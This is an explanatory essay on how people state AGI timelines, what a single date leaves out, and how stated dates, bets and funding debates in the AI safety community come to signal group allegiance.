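# "What are your timelines?" Stated AGI dates as a sign of where people stand

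## Where the question came from and what an answer says

In discussions of artificial intelligence, a person's "timeline" is their estimate of when the technology will reach some milestone. The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can, though people define the threshold differently. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, commonly start conversations by asking for someone's timeline. Andrew Marantz described "What are your timelines?" in *The New Yorker* in March 2024 as a conversation starter at gatherings in the San Francisco Bay Area.

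People often answer with a single year, or a word such as "short" or "decades". Listeners take the answer both as a forecast and as a sign of where the speaker stands. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), complains that people treat short against long timelines as a contest, "affiliate with one side or the other" and boast when new evidence favours their side. How much listeners can learn about the speaker's forecast from a one-word answer depends on what the speaker left out.

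### What a complete answer contains

To check someone's AGI date or compare it with another person's, you need to know what milestone they mean, how likely they think it is to arrive in each year, and which statistic, such as the median, they used to pick a single year.

The milestone causes the most confusion. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may be timing: a system with particular capabilities; some effect in the physical world; the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome; AI taking over AI research, with humans functionally out of the loop; a visible AI takeover; and the death of every human. Someone could give an early date for the first and think the last will never happen. Mowshowitz adds that people now typically mean some form of superintelligence, AI that outdoes humans at approximately everything, which is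 a higher bar than AGI.

A speaker who is careful about capability can still mislead a listener who cares about jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027. Alexander separates this from the "diffusion gap", the time between that AI existing and AI actually doing half of those jobs, which includes release, regulation and training for particular uses. A reader negotiating a bet in the comments combined the two estimates and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI replaces half of knowledge-work positions by 2030, so the same beliefs lead to 25% for one event and about 6% for the other.

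*Updating my AI timelines* (Matthew Barnett, 2022) gave a detailed answer with three dates, any of which a listener could have quoted accurately. The milestone was the first year in which the world's total economic output grows by more than 30%, or an event of comparable significance. Barnett's median was about 2047, and the most likely single year was about 2035. Those figures allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance of being fundamentally wrong. Without those allowances, Barnett leaned weakly towards betting on a date before 2039. AGI, on some definitions, could come much sooner than this milestone.

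Koby Lewis discussed the choice of statistic in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, posted in April 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the AI safety debate takes place. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur's summary, *AI experts clarify AGI timeline definitions, favoring median over mean*, a person who says "two years" may mean the expected value (the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability), the median (the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived) or some other percentile. Lewis prefers the median or another percentile because the expected value is undefined if AGI might never come.

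Suppose a speaker gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2034, and a 20% chance of never arriving. That leaves a 30% chance that it arrives after 2034. The speaker could fairly answer "2034" because it is the median. "2029" is also a fair answer, at least to someone who wants to know how soon to be ready, because a 25% chance is high enough to justify preparing.

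There is no mean date. To take an average, the speaker would multiply each year by its probability and add up the results, but a fifth of the probability is on "never", which has no year. Counting "never" as infinitely late makes the average infinite. The speaker can leave "never" out, but the average then depends on how the latest dates are spread, which nobody has described. If the first 25 points of probability centre on 2028, the next 25 on 2032 and the last 30 on 2060, the average is 2041. Moving that last group to 2100 raises the average to 2056, while the median stays at 2034.

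Leaving out "never" also moves the median. Half of 80% is 40%, and if the probability builds up evenly between 2029 and 2034, it reaches 40% at the end of 2032. So "2032, if it happens at all" is a third honest answer. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which forecasters often quote, has no upper end here because the cumulative probability never reaches 90%.

Real forecasts are just as hard to summarise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a full probability curve for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the version that Forethought reproduces, the curve peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who hears "four years" will picture three to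 five, and that "no idea when it will happen" would be a better summary. He admits that this summary undersells the curve, since 63% of the probability falls within the current US presidential term and the next.

Comparing two different statistics can also exaggerate a change of mind. According to a summary in the Longterm Wiki, Kokotajlo and colleagues objected that major newspapers had compared the group's old most likely year with its new median and so overstated how far the forecast had moved. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines*, one reader suggested quoting the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as a remedy, as American universities do for the test scores of admitted students. Another replied that three numbers would confuse over 90% of people.

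Another commenter there usually states probabilities close to an independent impression, meaning the view reached before adjusting for what other people think, so that forecasters do not end up copying one another. After the adjustment, this commenter's spread is a bit wider and the median is later. The difference is small in this case, but a listener cannot tell which of the two views a speaker has given, even when the speaker gives percentiles.

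### From 2016 to *AI 2027*

People who gave a date for AGI used to have to defend it at length. Helen Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, recalls when it was bold to claim that anything like human-level AI might appear before 2050. She cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 arguing that there was a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

The philosopher William MacAskill calls what happened the following year the Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017. He described it in December 2025, after Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, asked Effective Altruism Forum readers to test his account of the past in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. As MacAskill remembers it, a couple of leading safety researchers began to argue for five-year timelines because of scaling, the idea that AI would keep improving as developers gave it more computing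 power and data. Many others at the time expected ten to twenty years. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the DeepMind programs that mastered the board game Go, had already unsettled people.

Eight-year-old memories may be unreliable, but Ord replied in the same thread with records. In 2017 Ord had asked well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to plot their probability of AGI by each year, without seeing one another's curves. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Five of them fell between 2032 and 2035, but the full range was 55 years.

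In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the report that gave the debate its most familiar number. Its method is called biological anchors. Cotra started from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs, asked what it would cost to train an AI model of that size to do the hardest tasks humans do, and then projected when someone would be able and willing to pay. Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today* gives the results as a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalls the median as roughly 2050 and says the numbers would have been meaningfully different on a different day or with the question framed differently.

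The report's milestone was transformative AI, which Cotra defined as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution. That meant economic growth speeding up tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, if people used the software everywhere it was profitable. The world economy would then more than double within four years. People have often remembered the median as a date for AGI, a much less demanding milestone. Yudkowsky, who had attacked the report's method, described it that way in 2025. Barnett replied in the thread with the definition and said a median around 2050 was still reasonable for a change of that size.

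By 2022 people were posting their timelines as personal statements, and posting updates when they changed. Cotra reported a considerably shorter timeline than before, and wrote that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong over two years. Barnett, writing in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared, listed almost everyone else's move towards earlier dates as one reason for doing the same. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch agreed on one milestone, the point at which AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Even with this shared definition, their medians were 13, 4 and 40 years away respectively, although Ord finds a lot of overlap between the curves behind those medians.

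*AI 2027*, a step-by-step story of AI automating AI research, followed in April 2025. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began but had moved later by publication, and people still argue about whether the title was wise. After it came out, many people outside the field had heard of at least one timeline.

### How "short" and "long" moved

The labels "short timelines" and "long timelines" have never referred to a fixed number of years. According to Toner, before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years, so preparation should begin. People with long timelines replied that they saw no sign of it coming in the next 30 years or so, and that bias and surveillance deserved the attention instead. By 2025, Toner found, the estimates of both industry leaders and traditional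 sceptics had moved to between three and twenty years.

Forethought gives an example from each end of the range. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Erdil, Ord's example of long timelines, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ten years earlier, someone who expected that within two decades would have been said to have short timelines.

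A speaker can therefore change camps while keeping the same date. When Ord gave an AGI median of 2034 in 2017, it was 17 years away, which was short by the standard of the day. At the end of 2026 it is eight years away, and some people would consider it long. Ord's current median, 2038, is for transformative AI rather than AGI, so the four-year difference doesn't show that he now expects AGI later. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord says a common mistake is to use the same words when forecasting very different things.

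The labels depend on the audience as well as the year. A commenter on the forum copy of Toner's essay described someone asking a roomful of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. The physicists laughed, and the answer was "not in our lifetimes". Yudkowsky thinks ChatGPT changed which opinions earn contempt among the people he argues with. He wrote that it is now possible to lose a lot of credit for giving a median more than 30 years away.

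### What listeners infer from a date

A stance marker is a statement that shows the speaker's position or group in addition to its literal content. AGI dates work this way whether or not the speaker wants them to. After offering to bet against people with short timelines, Barnett seemed to have gained an unintended reputation as "a long AI timelines guy". Listeners tend to guess from a year alone what the speaker thinks about scaling, how urgent the problem is, which work is worth doing and whom to trust. These guesses all have some basis, but any of them can be wrong.

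A late AGI date can reflect something other than doubt about scaling. Barnett's median was 2047 even though he thought more highly of scaling than before, partly because he expected regulation to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years. Still, a person's view of scaling is probably the most natural thing to guess from their date, since the researchers who argued in 2017 that AGI was five years away were enthusiasts for scaling.

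A person's AGI date is weaker evidence than it seems of how urgent they think the problem is. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, says that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". A person can expect AGI in twenty years and still think that is too little time to make it safe.

An early date suggests working on quick projects, and a late one suggests building careers and institutions. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value, and other slow projects may be worth starting too. One commenter under *Broad Timelines* gives even odds of fully automated AI research within five years. The commenter accepts that the spread should be wide but still wants most people to concentrate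 on the early scenarios, arguing that the world is less prepared in them and effort goes further. Ord and the commenter differ over dates, but much of their disagreement is about where effort does the most good, which a listener could not learn from either median.

The guess about trust is sometimes right. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* admits that their median for superintelligence is decades away after talking with some colleagues and single-digit years away after talking with Kokotajlo and others. At that time, the participant's date partly reflected whom they had recently talked to. The commenter who reports an independent impression is trying to exclude other people's views as far as possible, yet the two could easily name the same year.

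Some people have kept their timelines private because they expected others to draw conclusions from them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's thread remembers a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded that this be kept confidential. They were afraid that others who heard this would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, and would miss the part about the risk.

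## The case for stating a date

People who defend stating a date say it lets others challenge the speaker's assumptions, helps people choose what to work on, and shows outsiders that the problem is urgent.

### Saying it where others can correct it

In the December 2025 thread about Open Philanthropy's past beliefs, Yudkowsky wrote that he had shaken his head at the title of *AI 2027*. He thought its authors would lose credibility when 2027 came, and that they were accepting that loss for short-term gains at the expense of more cooperative people. He hadn't objected before publication because he didn't expect it to make a difference.

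Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed, replying that people who believe AGI is that close should say so loudly and publicly, so that they can stand corrected if it doesn't happen and others treat the problem with the right urgency. They can be corrected only if they name a year, because nobody can show that "soon" was wrong.

Kokotajlo, one of the authors, also replied. He said the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained, and that he had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like" for a while. That was his third choice in the survey the team used to pick a name, after "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027", and even that option had 2027 in its web address. A colleague added that the title named a scenario set in a year they found plausible and roughly the most likely, and that it was obviously not a confident prediction. A comment under *Analyzing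 a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes the footnote on the scenario's front page, which put the authors' median "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts".

By the authors' own numbers, an uneventful 2027 would be only weak evidence against them, but most people won't judge it that way. Ord points out that many news outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction, and he expects some people to write off the authors, or everyone associated with them, when the year passes. One LessWrong commenter thought the choice of year hardly mattered. The commenter argued that if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody still calls it a normal technology, nobody will mind the title, and if it hasn't, "AI 2029" would have been no better a title.

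People who give numbers also face the harshest public correction. Commenters in the thread complained that Cotra was being blamed for the median in her report, while Yudkowsky, who had never published an official forecast, had little to answer for. One did not want to reward people for "joking predictions instead of 100-page reports". Yudkowsky answered that it is better to say "I don't know" than a lot of wrong things.

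### Choosing what to work on

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that talk about timelines was overrated. Surveys and books by respected researchers had already shown that AGI this century was reasonable to expect, and he doubted that slightly better evidence of the same kind would persuade anyone who still disagreed. He also thought that knowing what was coming helped less than people imagined. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues had been highly confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images, but they still had to wait until each system appeared to study its risks and coordinate with other organisations.

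His main claim was that most of the right actions are the same across the plausible range of dates. A deadline of one year would call for a different plan than a deadline of a hundred, but within a narrower range, companies needed to assess risks more rigorously, governments needed competent staff and had to start regulating seriously, and somebody needed to do basic safety research.

A safety researcher replied that deadlines matter more in technical work. With five years left, this researcher would scale up the most promising existing methods, despite their flaws. With ten, they would look for new ideas that others could scale up later. With twenty, they would spend more time mentoring people and working out what the problems are. On this view, the ratio between two deadlines matters more than the gap, so a research plan differs much more between five and ten years than between twenty and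 twenty-five. The date also suggests what kind of AI to prepare for. If AGI comes within ten years, developers will almost certainly have built it with current deep learning methods, but if it comes later, they may have used something else. The researcher guessed that 25–50% of people in AI safety would find better forecasts useful for similar reasons.

Another commenter argued that when a project's result is useful only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles what a funder should be willing to pay for the result. Brundage accepted that very expensive choices, such as whether to fund a preferred AI company, could depend more on dates than policy work did, and said he would probably mention this as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the piece.

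A third critic considered how governance work should differ if AGI came before or after 2030. Before 2030, one of fewer than 15 companies would probably build it, so persuading their staff to take the risks seriously would be a good use of time. The critic was 70% confident that national policy would be too slow to have strong positive effects. After 2030, more companies and some governments would be in the race, so working with governments and building a safety community in China would be more valuable. A commenter objected to the idea of "having" a five-year or a fifteen-year timeline, because moving your median by two years changes your probability of AGI before any given date by only a few percentage points. The commenter preferred to ask which plans will have helped if AGI arrives in 2030, a question that people with different medians can work on together.

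These replies make a good case that large differences in dates matter for some kinds of work, but a much weaker one for asking whether someone's median is 2031 or 2033.

### Convincing people outside the field

In 2022 Brundage thought existing AI systems were alarming enough to get policymakers' attention without a date. He had changed his mind by the time he left OpenAI in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that most policymakers won't act unless they see the situation as urgent, so if it is urgent, someone has to explain credibly why. He compared this to the many warnings about pandemics before COVID. He still described many of the right policies as fairly independent of the exact timeline, but he now wanted forecasts to help get governments to adopt those policies soon.

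Brundage also saw limits to this, since governments might move slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous. People often dismiss claims of rapid progress as hype when they come from industry, which was one reason he wanted to make them from outside it. In 2022 he had said he would be swayed by several past cases of people sensibly changing their plans because of timeline research. The reason he gave in 2024 was a general view of how policymakers behave, which is weaker evidence than he had asked for.

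Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. She argued in 2025 that people already knew enough about the danger to act and should talk less about timelines. She wrote that a plan is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing if every small update to a forecast changes it. She offered a pause as a plan that makes sense whether AGI comes early or late. She had seen people abandon projects that might have had the most impact in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. They treated their median date for AGI as a cut-off after which work would no longer count.

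Elmore conceded that a good estimate could be useful for outreach, and gave *AI 2027* as an example. One commenter thought she had underrated this use. The commenter argued that people who have followed AI for years may know enough, but most of those who could make the most important decisions don't, and that forecasts based on data had already got some governments interested. Elmore replied that dates create panic and tempt people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence behind it. The commenter agreed that this sometimes happens. But a specific forecast can also help someone who vaguely feels that AGI is inevitable and that nothing can be done. The models also sometimes give later dates than the mood at AI companies and Bay Area house parties would suggest.

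### Planning for a range of dates

Ord wants people to keep forecasting but to stop choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed people have disagreed about AGI for years, and he thinks a narrow range is reasonable only if you are almost sure that none of them sees things more clearly than you. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years.

He also warns against using the uncertainty as an excuse. A mayor who hears from experts that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they may not agree until it is too late to do much.

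Ord recommends that governments and universities prepare more for early AGI than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. He worries that people who already work on AI risk may have moved from hedging against an early date to betting on one. He thinks people should also back plans that would not work today, because by 2035 the United States will have another president, the leading AI companies may be different, and China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to export controls. When someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that about half the time it will still be their best option after they account for the chance that AGI arrives first.

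The commenter who gives even odds of fully automated AI research within five years draws a different conclusion from the same facts. If the world will change a lot by 2035, it is easier to design useful work for the next few years, when less will have changed. The commenter also thinks early scenarios are riskier, and that work aimed at them will help in later scenarios more often than work aimed at later scenarios will help in early ones. The opposing argument they find most sympathetic is that more people should try to make a good future better, as well as to avoid a catastrophe, and that this work may achieve more if AGI comes late.

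Two people can both plan for a wide range of dates and still sensibly put their effort in different places, because the best choice depends on how likely they think each date is. Suppose work aimed at early AGI is useless if AGI comes late, and vice versa. With a one in five chance of early AGI, which is Ord's figure for transformative AI within five years, early-focused work has to do more than four times as much good in its scenario as late-focused work does in its own to be the better choice. At even odds, it only has to do slightly more. If early-focused work keeps some of its value when AGI comes late, as the commenter expects, it needs even less of an advantage.

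Single dates can also make two people seem further apart than they are. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together for what he expected to be a debate. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, earlier than the median on the curve that Ord had reproduced. The dates are 13 years apart, but they are for different events. Patel also compared their estimates of how likely it is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo over 50%.

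They agreed that the difference was not huge, and that either probability was high enough for the world to need a serious plan. The difference can still matter to an individual. By the reasoning Ord applied to books, a project that won't become useful until 2029 keeps about 80% of its value on Erdil's number and less than half on Kokotajlo's. Their main disagreement about timing was whether AI could keep making AI research much more efficient with a fixed amount of computing power and little new real-world data. A listener could not have learned that from either date, 2027 or 2040, but asking why the dates differed was a good way to find out.

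### Putting money on a date

Anyone can name a year without risking anything, so people sometimes ask forecasters to bet on it. A person who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to accept an ordinary bet, because they couldn't collect if they were right. The optimist therefore has to pay first, which gives the pessimist money to spend before the predicted catastrophe. If the world survives, the pessimist pays back a larger sum.

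Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface then.

You can't work out Yudkowsky's probability that the world would end by 2030 from the stakes of this bet unless you know what borrowing would have cost him. One commenter in the December 2025 thread described it as an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030, which ignores 13 years of interest. Money that earns 5.5% a year above inflation doubles in that time, so a person who would otherwise borrow at that rate could accept the terms while being certain that the world will survive. Caplan called the bet primarily one that real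 interest rates would stay below 5.5%. At a real rate of 2%, $100 grows to about $129 by 2030, and Yudkowsky would break even if he gave the end of the world a 35% chance.

In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He thought the bet was worthwhile if the purpose was to get two prominent people on record. Yudkowsky said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, so he wanted Caplan's winning streak on the side of humanity's survival. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date.

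Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, later accepted the same terms for $250 against $500. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a much larger bet. His counterparty gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay back €20,000 plus inflation. Since the debt doubles in less than four years, Colbourn is in effect borrowing at about 20% a year above inflation, which is much harder to explain as a cheap loan. He says in the comments on that post that a smaller sum would not have had the same impact. The bet is good evidence that he is serious, but because the money went to a cause he supports, it is hard to separate his forecast from his wish to fund and publicise that cause.

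Someone who refuses a bet on timelines may have no use for the prize. Kokotajlo had short timelines in 2020 and didn't want a money bet at any odds. He said he could take out a low-interest loan if he needed cash, but he lacked knowledge and help. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020), he suggested paying people with later dates to talk with him on the record, or to admit publicly that he was right if they came to agree with him. He also proposed a swap: the other person would spend a share of their working hours on his projects for five years, and he would then do the same for them for the rest of his life. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher with longer timelines, turned down the swap because he thought he might have 10 to 100 times less impact on research that didn't excite him.

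Bets on what AI can do avoid the problem of collecting after a catastrophe, but the stakes can still mislead readers about how confident the bettors are. In December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out a bet between Brundage and the sceptic Gary Marcus on ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brundage staked $20,000 that AI will be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus staked $2,000 that it won't, with the money going to charity. At those odds, Brundage should be at least 91% confident. However, both men promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the loser only gives up the choice of charity. They also told readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

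MacAskill and two others made a larger bet in August 2026, putting up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US economic output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any point up to the end of 2033. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, and neither would a change in the statistics that counted AI systems as people. The odds imply a 20% chance. If everyone is betting to make money, MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower, but MacAskill could believe 25% or 90% and accept the same terms. The bet also doesn't show when anyone expects AGI, since a person who expects a long gap between AGI and its spread through the economy could expect AGI in 2028 and still side with Moll.

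## The case that stated dates work as badges

Critics of stated dates make three complaints, which they often conflate. They say that money and careers push people towards particular dates, that people use dates to sort one another into camps, and that naming a year harms the speaker's own thinking. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, people could form camps around dates even if money and careers had no effect on the forecasts.

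### Incentives to give an early or a late date

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked in AI safety research, published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that people who say AGI is near find it easier to attract money, so early dates spread whether or not the evidence supports them. She also argued that people keep their reasons for expecting AGI soon private if they think those reasons would help others build it, so outsiders have to take the dates on trust. Critics who might correct the public's impression meet hostility from people in the field.

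Taylor's evidence about critics came from Twitter. Gary Marcus had quoted the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio as saying that deep learning needed extending to reasoning and causality. Marcus added that he himself had been saying much the same since 2012, and other AI researchers criticised him. Taylor thought that if everyone in the field already knew about these limits, as some of them implied, then somebody had duped the many non-experts who expected AGI soon. But the researchers may have been hostile simply because Marcus seemed to be claiming credit for the idea. After one researcher she had quoted said she had left out some context, Taylor apologised and added a note.

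Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam" for what might be honest but biased reasoning. His main reply was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards late dates. He compared Taylor's essay to one that lists the reasons people might be biased towards the Democratic Party without considering bias towards the Republicans. He argued that evidence shouldn't change your mind if you could collect the same sort of evidence whether or not the claim was true. He suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Taylor answered that she couldn't have made an equally good case for bias towards late dates without lying, and that courts still hear cases even though a lawyer could argue either side.

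Another commenter wrote that late dates were the dominant view among AI researchers, and listed statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. Researchers who had lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, worried that hype would cause another. This gave them a financial reason to sound cautious, just as start-ups had a financial reason to sound excited. Taylor accepted that there was pressure towards mainstream opinions and said it could be added to the model with the other pressures, but nobody measured which was stronger.

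Six years later, a commenter who had been sympathetic to Taylor's side wrote that AI boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right in 2019 that people drastically underrated AI. The commenter added that "AGI" might have been the wrong name for what was coming. This doesn't refute Taylor's account of the incentives, since biased people can be right. But she had said that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. Her claim of a scam therefore depended on a technical judgement, and the incentives she listed couldn't show whether that judgement was correct.

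AI companies are the natural place to look for this bias, because they raise money on the promise of what they will build and so have an obvious motive to predict early dates. According to a commenter in Yudkowsky's December 2025 thread, Anthropic's official public prediction is a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027, which is close to the date Amodei gave in January 2025. However, people can soon check a date that near, and a company that cared only about impressing investors might prefer one that always stayed a few years away.

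Dates from people outside the companies are a better test. Kokotajlo had short timelines in 2020, before he worked at OpenAI, and still had them in 2026, after he left, although by then his reputation partly rested on an early date. People who expect AGI soon also have more reason to join an AI company, so early dates would be common among staff even if their salaries had no effect on what they believed.

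A commenter's memory of a confidential talk in 2018 supports Taylor's claim about secrecy but counts against her claim about money, because the hosts were hiding the kind of date that was supposed to help people raise funds. One reader of this recollection wished that people in that position would publish hashes of their beliefs. A hash is a code computed from a text that reveals nothing about the text but can later prove that the author had already written it. A commenter under Taylor's essay had proposed the simpler approach of publishing the whole probability distribution, saying what share of the reasoning behind it is private, and explaining the rest.

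### Dates as a sign of membership

Yudkowsky says he has long been telling people to stop "trading their stupid little timelines as if they were astrological signs". He thinks they have since switched to trading made-up numbers for p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who swap star signs learn which type the other person is supposed to be, and neither has to give a reason. Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, observed in December 2024 that many people who gave short dates for AGI also gave no reasons.

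The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was reluctant to publish his probabilities because he thought doing so contributed to "shallow coalition-forming". People who name similar years can feel like allies without having compared their reasons. He had noticed that the people he talked to expected AGI soon for a wide variety of reasons. Many good arguments may support that conclusion, or these people may have shared an assumption he hadn't understood. But they were also a heavily selected group, and some of them might have come to expect AGI soon for another reason and found the arguments afterwards.

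Benson-Tilsen also worried that people weren't separating "I think AGI comes soon" from a commitment to work together to prevent extinction. If a group treats those as one belief, a member who doubts the date can sound as if they are leaving the cause. That would be a mistake in his case, because he gave AGI a 3–10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and put his median at about 2075, but still expected it to kill everyone when it came. A listener who heard only "2075" would probably have assumed he wasn't worried.

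A commenter under *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, one of a few people who publicly give "long" timelines, wishes someone more prominent would do the same while still warning that superintelligence would kill everyone. Otherwise, the commenter suggests, the movement could deservedly lose credibility for crying wolf if today's language models turn out not to lead to superintelligence, even though the danger might be only five or fifteen years further off. The commenter isn't sure that credibility works this way.

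Sceptics of early AGI sometimes say that people in AI circles treat them as outsiders. The complaint is plausible, but the evidence for it here is mostly personal testimony, and people with early dates used to make the same complaint. One commenter in Yudkowsky's thread repeats a rumour that academics told Open Philanthropy that the people at his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were cranks, and that the foundation feared associating with them would hurt its credibility. The commenter says the foundation's write-up of a grant to MIRI partly supports the rumour: it could have given anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, and chose the lowest figure because of the signal it would send.

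Agreement on a date can do damage even when the date is right. Benson-Tilsen described how this could happen among funders who all correctly believe that projects useful within ten years matter most. If each pays for the top few projects on its list without checking what the others are funding, quick projects get too much money and a project that would help in thirty years gets none. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders see no good ones to support.

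Opponents can also treat someone's forecast as a creed. When Yudkowsky called Cotra's median a "doctrine", a friend of Cotra's objected that she had also given AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2036. If it does, someone who said 40% will have given that outcome less than three times the probability she did. Another commenter compared her median to a life expectancy. In 1990 a 52-year-old American woman could expect to live about 30 more years, but nobody would have taken that figure to mean her insurer was convinced she would die in 2020.

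### Did approval set Open Philanthropy's dates?

The most detailed accusation of this kind concerns late dates. In December 2025 Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of having held badly mistaken views about AI and let them control funding. He made the same charge against effective altruists more generally, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. His examples were Cotra's median and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5%. He recalled the foundation's staff telling him that both were representative, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to start from roughly those views.

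Yudkowsky thinks the staff were earnest but didn't realise how hard it is to keep what pleases "our funders and friends" out of one's beliefs. In his account, the foundation settled on opinions that balanced the likely reactions of the various people it cared about. He had mocked the same habit in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue he published in December 2021. One character proudly says that he moved his estimate towards those of people he instinctively regards as "fellow tribesmembers of slightly higher status", whom he calls credible for short. The dialogue also cites "Platt's law", the observation that would-be forecasters of AI tend to settle on thirty years because it sounds reasonable. Cotra's median, thirty years after her report, fits this well.

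Yudkowsky said in advance that he would change his mind if shown evidence that, before ChatGPT, people with earlier dates or higher estimates of the risk had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Showing that the foundation had let people argue for earlier dates or invited them to give talks would not be enough.

People who replied conceded part of the charge. A safety researcher with some inside knowledge of the foundation agreed that "~30 year median timelines" and about a 10% risk were fair summaries of its views around 2020. But the researcher, who had once worked at a research centre the foundation funded, remembered asking a member of the foundation's staff for their opinion on something. The staff member refused to answer, so that grantees wouldn't fit their beliefs to the funder's. The researcher found the refusal frustrating,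 but it is the opposite of what you would expect from a funder that wanted people to repeat its dates.

Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's AI-risk work from 2016 to 2022, replied that a date and a funding decision are different things. In 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He now puts it at over 50% by about 2031, and accepts that his earlier view may count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he says he spent significant time asking what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and that a 10–50% chance by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. He also thinks following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted less policy work and more money spent quickly.

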